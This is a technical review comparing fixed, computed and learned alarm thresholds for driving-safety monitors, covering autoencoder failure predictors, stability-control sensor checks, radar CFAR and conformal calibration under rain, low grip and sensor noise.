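In nominal conditions, the false-alarm rate stayed below the accepted rate at both the 5% and 1% settings. In unexpected conditions, it was nearly three times the accepted rate at the 5% setting and nearly six times at the 1% setting. Stocco and colleagues had expected a rise, because the altered tracks looked very different from the training laps even when the weather was too mild to cause a crash. Moving from the 5% to the 1% setting removed more than nine-tenths of the false alarms in nominal conditions but only slightly more than half in unexpected conditions, and it lowered the detection rate by 21 percentage points.

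The accepted rate holds only for conditions like those in the calibration data, because the calculation doesn't account for changes such as rain. If rain raised every error in the worked example by a quarter, about 9% of unsmoothed scores would exceed the 1% threshold. Limits on miss rates fail in the same way. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set an object detector's threshold on clear days to miss at most 20% of objects, but the detector missed 28% to 36% at night.

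The DAVE-2 counts can also be used to test whether the extra alarms carry information. In bad weather at the 5% setting, 33% of the counted alarms came shortly before the car crashed or left the road, compared with 2.3% of the windows without an alarm. But the counts leave out repeated false alarms, and including them would probably reduce the 33% to about 6%. That is still more than twice the rate for windows without an alarm, but a warning lamp that is lit for half of a wet drive is little help to a driver deciding when to take over.

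Evidence from other driving software gives even weaker support. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that the unfamiliarity of the image was almost useless for predicting a planner's failures. Monitors that used the planner's internal data scored much better, but high scores could be misleading. For failures defined by the car's heading, knowing only whether the car had been told to turn gave an area under the ROC curve of 79.5%. The high scores came largely from distinguishing turns from straight driving, and much less from identifying the dangerous turns.

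### Later monitors with fixed thresholds

A better score can improve detection without an adaptive threshold. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), Grewal, Tonella and Stocco kept the gamma fit but replaced the image error with a measure of the driving network's uncertainty. They trained copies of DAVE-2 from different random starting points and measured how much the copies' steering angles differed. With 50 copies, the monitor caught 94% of failures on average, and 96% of its alarms were true. On the same drives, SelfOracle caught 79% of failures, and 60% of its alarms were true.

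These averages probably overstate how well a fixed threshold would work. Grewal and colleagues tried five settings for each monitor and reported the one that worked best on the test drives. Engineers cannot make that choice before they have seen the failures. According to their description of the method, Grewal and colleagues counted false alarms on sunny drives, which would leave out any that rain caused while the car drove safely. Failures were also harder to catch in mild weather than in severe weather. Three seconds before a failure, the 50-copy monitor caught every case in severe weather but only 70% in milder weather.

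In *MARMOT*, Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) used a simpler rule because some of their scores did not fit any standard curve. Their monitor, MarMot, alters the camera image, runs the driving software on both versions and compares the steering. For example, mirroring the image should reverse the steering angle. The score is the size of any discrepancy. They set the threshold 10% above the highest score from seven nominal laps. This rule gives no expected false-alarm rate, and it depends on the most extreme moment in those laps, so recording more laps can raise the threshold but never lower it.

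Ayerdi and colleagues tested MarMot on a small rover that followed a course marked with tape. With the mirrored image, it raised no false alarms on one circuit under normal conditions, but raised them on 10% of laps on the other. When they disturbed the images, the surroundings or the driving network mildly enough that the rover stayed on course, false alarms occurred on 8% to 53% of laps, depending on the circuit and the disturbance. MarMot caught every failure caused by a faulty driving network, but only 35% to 65% of those caused by disturbed images. They write that finding a good threshold may take more research and a different solution for each monitor.

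Their comparison with SelfOracle shows that a threshold rule may not work as well in a new setting. With the same 10% margin, SelfOracle's variational autoencoder caught all the weather failures in a simulator but only about 10% of the disturbed-image failures on the rover, partly because the rover often left the course soon after a disturbance began.

*DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) used SelfOracle's gamma threshold at the 5% setting. Its variational autoencoder caught 80% to 94% of failures across three driving models, with false alarms on 10% to 15% of normal windows in bad weather. On DAVE-2, it caught 84% of failures with 14.7% false alarms. Both figures are slightly higher than SelfOracle's, so part of the gain may come from a different trade-off between missed failures and false alarms. At a 1% setting, it caught almost no failures, although SelfOracle had caught more than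 half on DAVE-2 at that setting.

Fixed thresholds can also make false alarms less disruptive if each triggers a different response, as in DeepGuard, which has three. A score above 0.05 leads at most to a warning, a score above 0.059 also slows the car, and a score above 0.069 triggers emergency braking and hands control to the driver. These responses prevented 87% to 89% of the failures that DeepGuard had predicted. If light rain raised the score only slightly, a false alarm would cause a needless warning instead of an emergency stop.

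### Frozen thresholds with less grip and slower sensors

The best evidence for a fixed threshold under changed conditions comes from a monitor that doesn't use images. In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) monitored a controller that plans a simulated car's path 20 times a second. Each time, it plans 1.1 seconds ahead, choosing the path that best meets its objective without approaching another vehicle too closely or too fast. For every such limit, the calculation also gives a *multiplier*, which measures how much better the plan could meet that objective if the limit were slightly looser. *Dual stress* is a weighted sum of these multipliers. The controller computes them anyway, so the monitor needs almost no extra computing.

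Dual stress measures how hard it is to avoid a collision, which depends on more than distance. For a car heading straight at an obstacle, the multiplier is

max(0, *a*(wanted) − *a*(safe)), where *a*(safe) = (2/Δ*t*²)(γ(*d* − *d*(min)) − *v*Δ*t*)

The first acceleration is the desired one, and the second is the highest that is still safe. The time step Δ*t* is 0.05 seconds, *v* is the speed, *d* is the gap and *d*(min) is the smallest gap allowed. The constant γ, set to 0.35, controls how quickly the gap may shrink. If the car is 0.42 metres outside the minimum gap and the desired acceleration is zero, the multiplier is 2.4 at 3 metres a second and zero at 2 metres a second.

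Chahine and colleagues set the threshold for dual stress on 500 simulated drives through crossing traffic so that at most 10% of the safe drives set off an alarm. They tuned 15 conventional detectors to the same limit, using predicted distance, time to collision and required braking. They then kept all the thresholds fixed and ran 2,000 new drives, 309 of which ended in a collision that braking could have prevented. Dual stress warned in time for 213 of these (69%), and the conventional detectors together warned in time for 146 (47%). Dual stress alone caught 85, and the conventional detectors alone caught 18. A warning counted as timely if it came at least 0.1 seconds before the last moment for braking, much less than the four seconds required of SelfOracle.

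They repeated the 2,000 drives under eleven altered conditions without changing any threshold.

| Condition | Avoidable collisions | Caught only by dual stress | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 309 | 85 | 27.5% |
| Tyre grip 25% lower | 402 | 94 | 23.4% |
| Tyre grip 25% higher | 317 | 85 | 26.8% |
| Mass 20% lower | 305 | 84 | 27.5% |
| Mass 20% higher | 306 | 83 | 27.1% |
| Drive and brake force 20% lower | 346 | 92 | 26.6% |
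| Drive and brake force 20% higher | 309 | 85 | 27.5% |
| Sensor delay of 50 ms | 578 | 147 | 25.4% |
| Sensor delay of 100 ms | 969 | 192 | 19.8% |
| Sensor noise | 289 | 74 | 25.6% |
| 5% of measurements lost | 334 | 88 | 26.3% |
| 100 ms delay, noise and losses together | 1,066 | 181 | 17.0% |

The share changed little with mass and braking force, and fell by only four points when the tyres lost a quarter of their grip. It fell further when the measurements arrived 100 milliseconds late, and fell most when delay, noise and losses were combined. In those last two conditions, the conventional detectors alone caught 169 and 308 collisions, up from 18, so a car with slow or unreliable sensors would benefit from having both.

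These results are encouraging for a fixed threshold, but Chahine and colleagues report no false-alarm rates for the altered conditions. Lower grip could have doubled the false alarms without changing anything in the table. The share is also not a detection rate, because it compares dual stress with the other detectors.

To check whether the warnings were useful, Chahine and colleagues reran the 85 drives in which only dual stress had warned in time, and applied full braking from the moment of the alarm. The car avoided the collision in 82 of them, or 96.5%. They acknowledge that they have not run the matching control, in which the car brakes just as hard when no alarm has sounded. Without it, it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the timing of the alarm and how much from braking at all. A high success rate was also likely because they had selected drives in which the alarm came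 before the last moment for braking. They have not yet examined the three remaining collisions.

The simulated car was a one-tenth-scale model, and the other vehicles moved at constant speed. The lowest friction coefficient tested was 0.6, far above that of snow or ice. The simulation did not include rain or fog obscuring the car's view of the traffic. The results for delayed and noisy measurements suggest that poor sensing would do more harm than a slippery road.

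The monitor also departed from a strictly fixed threshold in two ways. It subtracted the typical stress of the first ten or so steps of each drive from every later value, so a fixed threshold on the difference amounts to a different threshold on the raw stress for each drive. When Chahine and colleagues moved from random crossing traffic to staged road scenes, they also set separate thresholds for cut-ins, merges and intersections. Even then, dual stress gave no early warning at the intersection when the crossing car was faster than about 2 metres a second, while the conventional detectors still warned about 4 seconds ahead.

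## The case for computing the threshold from speed, road grip and sensor noise

Engineers can often use physics to predict how much a healthy car's score will grow as conditions change. A car needs more room to stop at higher speed or on a wetter road, and a noisy sensor's readings differ more from their predicted values than a quiet one's. Supporters of a computed threshold want it to rise by the same amount as the score, using a formula that engineers can check by hand and on a test track. After a crash, an investigator can calculate the threshold from the recorded speed and sensor readings.

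Buerkle and colleagues argue that nobody can define a universal threshold for errors in an object's position or speed, because the danger of an error depends on the situation. An error of one metre can move a pedestrian from the pavement into the road, but it hardly matters for a parked car 80 metres away. They take 1 metre and 3 metres a second as typical of dangerous errors, and calculate from the sensor noise what their monitor can detect. For the check that places lidar points on a grid,

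smallest error sure to be caught = √2 × (cell size + safety margin) + 3 × uncertainty of the object's edge

The square root comes from the diagonal of a grid cell, which is the farthest a point can move without leaving its cell. With cells of 0.5 metres and a margin of 0.1 metres, the first term is 0.85 metres, so an edge uncertainty above 5 centimetres raises the guaranteed limit above 1 metre. In simulation the check did better than this worst case, reliably catching errors of 0.7 metres. It raised no false alarms until the noise in the objects' positions reached about 0.3 metres.

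A similar formula gives the smallest sudden error in speed that can be detected. If no real object accelerates at more than 7 m/s², updates come 0.1 seconds apart and each speed measurement is uncertain by 1 m/s, the smallest detectable jump is 7 × 0.1 + √2 × 1, or about 2.1 m/s. This agrees with the simulated results.

### Why a vehicle model errs in hard driving

In a healthy car, a residual would stay at zero if the model were perfect and the sensors had no noise. Many monitors for stability control use the *bicycle model*, which merges each axle's two wheels into one. It assumes that a tyre's sideways force grows in proportion to its slip angle, the angle between where the wheel points and where it travels. According to *Fault tolerant monitoring of vehicle lateral dynamics stabilization systems* (Ding, Schneider and colleagues, 2005), this model can be trusted when the speed is roughly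 steady and the sideways acceleration is below about 4 m/s².

Higher speed makes the second condition harder to meet. In a steady turn, sideways acceleration equals speed times *yaw rate*, the rate at which the car turns about its vertical axis. A yaw rate of 10 degrees a second produces a sideways acceleration of 1.7 m/s² at 10 metres a second but 4.4 m/s² at 25, so the model's assumptions hold for that yaw rate in town but not on a motorway. Low grip also makes the condition harder to meet. Grip, or the friction coefficient, is the largest force the tyres can exert on the road divided by the car's weight. With a grip of 0.3, the tyres can supply only 2.9 m/s², so the model fails well before sideways acceleration reaches the usual limit.

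Quick steering adds another error. Jeon and Lee (2016), in *Integrated Fault Diagnosis Algorithm for Motor Sensors*, explain that vehicle and tyre models match a car's behaviour closely in steady driving but less closely while its motion is changing. The residual then moves away from zero by an amount that depends on the strength and frequency of the input.

A better model would shrink these errors, but Ding and colleagues write that a nearly complete one would have an order above 30, compared with two for the bicycle model. They also report that the bicycle model describes more than 80% of driving situations well. A fixed threshold high enough for the rest is needlessly high for most of a journey.

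### The threshold selector

Engineers working on sensor failures in control systems came up with the idea of calculating the threshold from the model's error. Emami-Naeini, Akhter and Rock introduced the *threshold selector* in *Robust Detection, Isolation, and Accommodation for Sensor Failures* (1985) and applied it to a jet engine in *Effect of model uncertainty on failure detection* (1988). The selector is an inequality whose solution is the set of failures a monitor can detect. The best threshold depends on the sensor noise, the speed of the monitor's filters, the kinds of signal and failure the engineers expect, and a bound on the model's error.

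A much simplified version for a yaw-rate sensor shows the reasoning. Suppose that the model's prediction is never wrong by more than 10% and the noise never exceeds 1 degree a second:

threshold = 10% of the predicted yaw rate + 1 degree a second

The threshold is 1 degree a second on a straight road and 3 degrees a second in a bend with a predicted yaw rate of 20 degrees a second. A fixed threshold would have to be 3 degrees a second everywhere to avoid all false alarms.

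The smallest fault sure to set off the alarm is larger than the threshold, because model error and noise may offset part of the fault's effect on the residual. On the straight, a fault must exceed 1 + 1 = 2 degrees a second to be sure of detection with the computed threshold, and 3 + 1 = 4 with the fixed one. In the bend, the hardest manoeuvre, it must exceed 6 degrees a second with either. So if both thresholds have to avoid all false alarms, the computed one catches more faults only in calm driving.

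Swinton, McGookin and Thomson built a threshold whose parts are easy to follow, for a simulated six-wheeled rover on Martian terrain. In *Design of a Health Monitoring System for a Planetary Exploration Rover* (2024), they add three terms and smooth the total:

- a constant *c*, which they tune separately for heading and for speed;
- a dynamic term *d*, the absolute value of the control input after a filter has removed its slow changes, so that it grows when the commands change quickly;
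- a linear term *kR*, the residual *R* multiplied by a factor *k* that depends on the rover's estimated health.

Jeon and Lee use the same kind of filter on the input to widen the threshold for a simulated car when the input changes, and a second filter to smooth the threshold. The linear term, *kR*, is more questionable because it raises the threshold as the residual *R* grows. Ignoring the smoothing, the alarm sounds when *R* > *c* + *d* + *kR*, which for *k* below 1 means *R* > (*c* + *d*)/(1 − *k*). With *k* at 0.5, a fault has to produce twice the residual it would need to without the linear term. If *k* reaches 1, no steady residual can set off the alarm, and a sudden one can do so only before the smoothed threshold rises in response.

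When Swinton and colleagues injected a 10-degree gyroscope error into a rover, its heading residual passed the threshold. The threshold then followed the residual while the control system compensated. They consider this an advantage because a rover that has recovered can carry on without human help, but a car still needs the warning while its gyroscope is wrong.

Their health estimate is also flawed. It measures uncertainty about whether the rover's performance has degraded, so a 90% chance of degradation gives the same value as a 10% chance. They compared the adaptive threshold with a static one on a straight and a winding path but reported no false-alarm rates.

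### Thresholds in stability control

*A Model-Based Failsafe System for the Continental TEVES Electronic-Stability-Program (ESP)* (Fennel and Ding, 2000) describes a model-based sensor monitor that the supplier Continental Teves was already producing in large volumes. By 2005, monitors in series-production cars used the other sensors to recognise the driving situation and changed their thresholds to suit it, according to *A New Concept for Yaw Rate Sensor Monitoring* (Ding and Massel, 2005). However, the thresholds changed in steps and were sometimes too high to be useful. The monitors also didn't account for banked roads, so the threshold had to rise there even in steady driving.

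Ding and Massel replaced the steps with a continuous formula. Their monitor estimates the yaw rate from the difference in speed between the left and right wheels and subtracts this estimate from the sensor's reading. It takes the threshold from a different comparison, between the measured sideways acceleration and a prediction based on steering angle and wheel speeds:

threshold = (error in sideways acceleration / speed) × max(1.5, β / 1°)

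Here β is the *sideslip angle*, the angle between the direction the car's body points and the direction it moves. Errors and angles are root-mean-square values, a kind of average over a short period. If the acceleration error is 0.5 m/s² and the car is moving at 20 metres a second with little sideslip, the threshold is about 2 degrees a second. If the error is 1 m/s² and the car is moving on ice at 10 metres a second with a sideslip angle of 8 degrees, the threshold is about 46 degrees a second. A broken yaw-rate sensor can't raise its own threshold, because the formula doesn't use that sensor.

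The monitor outputs a *fault probability*, which is 0.5 when the residual equals the threshold and moves towards 1 as the residual rises well above it or towards 0 as the residual falls well below it. Ding and Massel tested the monitor in a car by adding errors to the yaw-rate signal.

| Test | Fault added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circle on banked asphalt | 5 degrees a second | Probability rose from 0 to about 0.7 |
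| Handling course on wet asphalt | 40 degrees a second | Probability rose from about 0.5 to about 1 |
| Circle on ice | 40 degrees a second | Only faults above 50 degrees a second detectable |

The formula works well on banked asphalt, but the researchers acknowledge that on ice it could not have detected the fault they added. At 15 metres a second, a steady turn of 50 degrees a second would require a sideways acceleration of 13 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can supply even on a dry road. A simple limit on plausible readings would therefore catch a fault that large. Because the wheels slip on ice, the residual is large even in a healthy car. Raising the threshold prevents the resulting false alarms but does not make small faults easier to detect.

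A test in a BMW 545i raises a different question. Wikström (2006), in *Yaw Rate and Lateral Acceleration Sensor Plausibilisation*, starts from the general form

threshold = *c*₁ × model uncertainty + *c*₂

and simplifies it to two levels. The threshold was 0.12 radians a second (6.9 degrees) when speed, turning and steering movement were all moderate, and 0.3 (17.2 degrees) otherwise. Wikström added a fault of 5 degrees a second to a recorded drive on an asphalt handling course. The residual passed the lower level but never the higher one, and he concludes that the fault would have gone undetected without the adaptive threshold.

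However, he set the higher threshold to give no false alarms in the test manoeuvres, but allowed a false-alarm rate of 10% for the lower one, without giving the unit. A fixed threshold at the lower level would also have caught the fault, but with more false alarms in hard driving. The fault was also smaller than the lower threshold, so it could set off the alarm only when model error or noise pushed the residual at least 1.9 degrees a second in the same direction as the fault.

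### Following the noise

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Data–Mechanistic Approach to Sensor Fault Detection for Direct-Drive Electric Vehicle Motors*, measured both kinds of error for an electric car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive on the spot. Their monitor watches the sensors for motor current and motor speed. It divides the squared residual by the variance of the residual in healthy driving and raises an alarm when

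*r*²/σ² > *T*

If healthy residuals follow a bell curve, a standard table gives *T* for any accepted false-alarm rate. For a rate of 1% of samples, *T* is 6.6, so the alarm goes off when the residual exceeds 2.6 standard deviations. When the noise doubles, the residual must be twice as large to set off the alarm.

To compare versions of the monitor, Wang and colleagues made one sensor read five times too high after 40 seconds and repeated the test ten times. The rates are shares of sampling points.

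| Version | Delay | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic motor model, fixed threshold | 0.48 s | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| Model that allows for disturbances | 0.35 s | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| The same, with a filter on the residual | 0.18 s | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| The same, with an adaptive threshold | 0.12 s | 1.1% | 0.8% |

The last step reduced both missed faults and false alarms by about two-thirds, which moving along a single ROC curve cannot do. The fixed threshold was set at three standard deviations, which should give false alarms on 0.27% of samples if the noise is normally distributed with constant variance. The measured rate before the last step was thirteen times that, so the noise level probably varied a good deal, in which case a threshold that follows it should help. But most of the overall improvement came from the better model and the filter, which improve the score itself.

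A reading five times too high is easy to detect, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested constant offsets, slow drift or intermittent faults. The remaining false alarm rate of 1.1% may also be too high. Their test bench takes 1,000 samples a second, so 11 of them would trigger false alarms every second, and a practical monitor would have to wait for several in a row before raising an alarm.

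*Anomaly Detection from Cyber Threats via Infrastructure to Automated Vehicle* (2021) reports results for preset thresholds, tuned by trial and error starting from the size of the noise. In simulation, the monitor detected 72% of injected faults and flagged a healthy sensor in 6% of tests. The missed faults were too small for the threshold or too short for the monitor's filter. A lower threshold in quiet conditions might have caught some of the smaller faults.

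*A Novel Fault Detection Approach combining Adaptive Thresholding and Fuzzy Reasoning* (2012) states that an adaptive threshold can guarantee a constant false-alarm rate. *Distributed Observer-based Fault Detection over Intelligent Networked Multi-Vehicle Systems* (2026) suggests only that such a threshold may reduce false alarms as noise and operating conditions change. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because the guarantee depends on knowing the current noise and the shape of its distribution.

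### Braking earlier on a wet road

Emergency braking is a simpler case, because the relevant physics fits in one line. If a car travels at speed *v*, it covers a distance *vt* during the delay *t* before the brakes take hold. With a grip of μ it then slows at a rate of μ*g*, where *g* is 9.81 m/s²:

stopping distance = *vt* + *v*²/(2μ*g*)

Dividing the stopping distance by the speed gives the time to collision at which the car must react to a stationary obstacle, *t* + *v*/(2μ*g*). The table uses a delay *t* of one second. A grip μ of 0.8 is typical of dry asphalt, 0.4 of a slippery wet road and 0.2 of packed snow.

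| Speed | Grip | Stopping distance | Time to collision needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 m/s (45 km/h) | 0.8 | 22 m | 1.8 s |
| 12.5 m/s | 0.4 | 32 m | 2.6 s |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 0.8 | 65 m | 2.6 s |
| 25 m/s | 0.4 | 105 m | 4.2 s |
| 25 m/s | 0.2 | 184 m | 7.4 s |

Halving the grip changes the required time as much as doubling the speed. No single cutoff suits all five rows. A trigger fixed at 2.6 seconds leaves just enough time to stop on a dry road at 25 metres a second. On the wet road at that speed, the car starts to brake with 40 metres left but needs 80 to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 17.7 metres a second (64 km/h). A trigger at 4.2 seconds would avoid the crash.

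The earlier trigger also fires in more situations that would have ended harmlessly. In the extra 1.6 seconds, the driver may brake, the car ahead may turn off or a pedestrian may step back. If half of the remaining situations resolve themselves every 0.8 seconds, four times as many are unresolved at 4.2 seconds as at 2.6, and the earlier trigger makes the car warn or brake in all of them. The true ratio depends on how drivers behave in the rain. If they slow down and brake sooner, fewer situations will reach either trigger.

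How much grip matters also depends on the obstacle. If two cars travel at the same speed *v* on the same road, and the second brakes as hard as the first after a delay *t*, both need the same braking distance, so a gap of *vt* is enough whatever the grip. At 25 metres a second with a one-second delay, the gap needed is 25 metres on both dry asphalt and snow. A trigger that doubled its warning distance in the wet would be too cautious in this case. An earlier trigger is most justified for stationary traffic, crossing vehicles and pedestrians.

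In *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?*, an October 2026 article on the car site Motor1, Mihalascu lists vehicle speed, sensor confidence, the type of hazard and the manufacturer's calibration among the factors that affect when real systems brake. He mentions tyre grip and road surface only as factors in how hard a car must brake. Many systems warn first and brake hard only if the driver doesn't react, so an early trigger does less harm, as with DeepGuard's staged responses.

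### Constant false alarms in radar

Radar engineers have long computed thresholds from noise measured at the same moment, a method they call *constant-false-alarm-rate* detection, or CFAR. A radar divides the distance ahead into short bands called cells and measures the power that returns from each. To decide whether a cell contains an object, the cell-averaging version of the method takes the mean power in *N* neighbouring cells, usually half of them nearer and half further away. It skips the cells right next to the one it is testing, because a large object may spill into them. The threshold is a multiple α of that mean:

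α = *N*(*P*^(−1/*N*) − 1)

where *P* is the accepted false-alarm rate per cell. For 16 cells and one false alarm in 10,000, 10,000^(1/16) is 1.778, so α = 16 × 0.778, or about 12.5.

The formula assumes that noise power follows an exponential distribution, in which the chance of exceeding *k* times the mean is e^(−*k*). If the mean were known exactly, a multiplier of 9.2 would be enough, because e^(−9.2) is about one in 10,000. The extra margin allows for error in a mean estimated from only 16 cells.

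Raindrops reflect radar, as Sezgin and colleagues saw in their test hall. In a hypothetical example, rain makes the noise five times as strong, and a car ahead returns a fluctuating echo that averages 100 times the clear-air noise. The example leaves out the fact that rain also weakens the echo. The table compares the cell-averaging method with a threshold fixed at 9.2 times the clear-air noise.

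| Threshold | Air | False alarms (share of empty cells) | Chance of detecting the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Clear | 0.01% | 91% |
| Fixed | Rain | 16% | 92% |
| Cell-averaging | Clear | 0.01% | 88% |
| Cell-averaging | Rain | 0.01% | 56% |

In rain, the fixed threshold would make about one empty cell in six seem to contain an object, and the radar would be useless. The cell-averaging threshold keeps the false-alarm rate at one in 10,000, but the radar then detects the car in far fewer measurements. It can recover some of the lost detections by combining several measurements, since it measures many times a second.

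The method fails when the neighbouring cells are not a fair sample of the noise. If one of the 16 contains a lorry with an echo of 1,000 and the other 15 contain noise with an average power of 1, the mean of all 16 is 63 and the threshold rises from 12.5 to 790. A nearby motorcycle with an echo of 100, eight times the normal threshold, then goes undetected. Engineers call this *masking*, and it can hide a vulnerable road user behind or in front of a large vehicle.

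The edge of a rain shower causes the opposite problem. For a cell just inside the rain, half of the neighbours may lie in clear air and lower the mean. At the noise levels in the table, the false-alarm rate there rises to 0.3%, about 31 times the intended rate.

One way to reduce masking is to average the nearer and further neighbours separately and use the lower mean, so that a lorry on one side doesn't raise the threshold. But at the edge of the rain, the lower mean comes from the clear-air side, which causes still more false alarms. Using the higher mean reduces false alarms at the edge but makes masking worse. A third method sorts the 16 cells by power and bases the threshold on, for example, the twelfth weakest, so that up to four strong echoes have little effect. This method needs a different multiplier.

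### When grip and model error are uncertain

A computed threshold is only as good as its inputs. Critics point out that grip and model error are hard to know, especially in the conditions where they matter most. A car has no sensor that measures grip directly, and recognising a slippery road before braking on it is difficult.

Assuming the worst avoids the problem at a high price. A car that always allowed for a grip of 0.2 would react 7.4 seconds before reaching a stationary obstacle at 25 metres a second, even on a dry road. Supporters of computed thresholds answer that a rough estimate is still better than none, and the stopping formula bears them out. If a car starts braking at the distance that its assumed grip requires, and the true grip is lower, then

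impact speed = *v*√(1 − true grip/assumed grip)

On a wet road with a grip of 0.4, a car using an estimate of 0.8 hits the obstacle at 17.7 metres a second, with half of its original kinetic energy. With an estimate of 0.5, it hits at 11.2 metres a second, with a fifth of its original energy. Underestimating grip is a milder error, since a car using an estimate of 0.3 stops in time but reacts 1.1 seconds earlier than necessary. A carmaker could use a low estimate of grip for the warning and a higher one for hard braking, so that uncertainty about grip mostly causes extra warnings.

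Ding and colleagues propose measuring model error during the drive. Their system runs three versions of the bicycle model, each using two of three sensors (yaw rate, sideways acceleration and steering angle). The version that checks the yaw-rate sensor uses only the other two to predict both yaw rate and sideways acceleration. If the predicted sideways acceleration is far from the measured value, the model probably doesn't fit the current manoeuvre or road, so the system raises the yaw-rate threshold. If the acceleration matches but the yaw rate doesn't, the yaw-rate sensor is probably faulty.

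The system doesn't have to identify whether ice, a banked road or hard steering caused the error. It assumes that only one sensor fails at a time, since a faulty accelerometer would look like model error and raise the threshold for the yaw rate. After one sensor fails, the system switches to a constant threshold that catches only large faults in the others. Ding and colleagues call the results of more than 600 driving tests promising, but they report no detection or false-alarm rates.

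*An alternative paradigm of fault diagnosis in dynamic systems* (2022) addresses the related problem that a fault may raise the threshold meant to detect it. Its method computes the threshold from current measurements and a bound on the model's error, so that the threshold falls when a fault makes the residual grow. The rover's linear term has the opposite effect. Engineers still have to supply the bound, and if ice pushes the model's error above it, the monitor can raise false alarms.

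Ding and Massel's fault probability is useful when there is too much uncertainty to determine whether a sensor is faulty. On the wet handling course, it was about 0.5 even though the sensor was healthy. An on/off alarm cannot show this uncertainty, but a stability controller that receives the probability can intervene more cautiously until the car is driving steadily again.

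## The case for learning the threshold from data

To calculate a threshold, engineers need a model of how the monitor's score behaves when the car has no fault. Physics provides such a model for a yaw-rate residual or a stopping distance. But no formula gives how accurately an autoencoder will reconstruct an image of a wet street at night, or how far off a neural network's predicted path will be when lidar beams are missing. Supporters of learned thresholds argue that for such monitors, engineers have to learn the threshold from recorded driving. They can set a separate threshold for each kind of weather or road before the car goes on sale, or let the car keep adjusting the threshold in use.

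### A separate percentile for each condition

The simplest method is to record healthy driving in rain, compute the score of each window and set the rain threshold at a high percentile of those scores. With *n* recorded scores sorted from lowest to highest, the threshold is the score at

position = (*n* + 1) × (1 − accepted false-alarm rate), rounded up

For 999 windows and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th-lowest score. If the next window comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,000 places below, between and above the recorded scores. Ten of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 1%. This holds for any distribution of scores, so engineers don't need to fit a curve to them, whereas SelfOracle does fit one. The reasoning comes from *conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators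 developed from the late 1990s.

The method needs no examples of faults, but it needs a lot of fault-free driving data. A false-alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 windows, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the highest recorded score. Limiting false alarms to one an hour requires about an hour of three-second windows. Limiting them to one in 1,000 hours requires about 1,000 hours in rain, and as much again for each of fog and snow. Neighbouring windows are also very similar, so an hour in a single shower provides less information than an hour spread over twenty showers.

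*Evidence of Absence* (2026) shows how little data some learned thresholds are based on. Its monitor uses sound to warn of hazards hidden from the cameras, with a threshold learned from hazard-free recordings. With the accepted false-alarm rate set at 1%, 2% and 5% of windows, the monitor raised 58, 107 and 262 false alarms an hour on recordings reserved for testing. But the hazard-free sound totalled only about six minutes, so these hourly rates come from 6, 11 and 27 alarms, and one alarm more or less would change a rate by almost ten an hour.

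### A budget for misses

A percentile of healthy scores limits false alarms but leaves the miss rate to chance. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a method that can limit misses instead. It needs calibration data with labelled faults. For a monitor that checks an object detector, each calibration image might show several objects that the detector has overlooked, and the loss for that image is the share of them that the monitor fails to flag. Engineers start with a high threshold and lower it until the average loss, corrected for the number of images, is within a budget:

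(*n* × average loss + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ budget

The correction adds one imaginary image on which the monitor misses everything, because the next real image could be that bad. With a budget of 20% and 50 real images, the average loss on those 50 may be at most 18.4%, since (50 × 0.184 + 1)/51 is 0.2.

| Calibration images | Highest average loss allowed for a 20% budget |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0% |
| 9 | 11.1% |
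| 50 | 18.4% |
| 1,000 | 19.9% |

With fewer than four images, no threshold can meet the budget. With four or slightly more, the monitor needs a lower threshold than it would with many images, so it raises more false alarms. Taylor and colleagues calibrated an object detector's threshold this way, separately for each kind of weather. They point out that some budgets can't be met with any number of images, because the detector misses some objects at every threshold.

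The guarantee applies to the average over many possible calibration sets, so the threshold from a particular set can miss more than the limit allows. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on medical images of polyps, with a 10% limit on the miss share and 1,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits, the average miss share was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit, though some of the scatter came from the limited number of test images. A carmaker that calibrates once and uses the same threshold in every car would want a margin below the limit.

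The method also requires that lowering the threshold never increases the loss. A loss that counts only misses meets this condition, but one that combines misses and false alarms doesn't, because it falls at first and then rises as false alarms accumulate. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the guarantee can fail almost completely. More recently, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) gives guarantees for losses that can rise as well as fall, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the original method still works approximately if the calibration set is large enough relative to the number of thresholds considered.

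### When conditions mix

All these guarantees assume that the calibration data and the next moment of driving are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Weather breaks this assumption because it persists. Suppose that 90% of the calibration images show clear air and 10% show fog, and that one shared threshold misses 17% of faults in clear air and 47% in fog. The average miss rate is 20%, exactly the allowed rate. But when a car enters a fog bank, its monitor will miss 47% of faults until the car comes out.

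Separate thresholds for clear air and fog would solve this problem, but a smaller version of it would remain within each group. A rain threshold calibrated mostly in drizzle is too high or too low in a downpour. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, the expected loss in such cases is at most the budget plus the sum of a set of distances, one for each calibration image. Each distance is between 0 and 1 and measures how much that image's distribution differs from the current one. With 50 images and a distance of 0.01 for each, the limit rises from 20% to 70%. The true increase may be far smaller, but a limit of 70% is useless as a guarantee.

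If engineers know how the mix of conditions has changed, they can weight the calibration images to match. Suppose fog makes up 10% of the images but half of the driving on a coastal road in winter. Each foggy image then counts five times, and each clear one 0.56 times. This works only if faults in fog are as hard to catch on the coast as they were in the calibration images.

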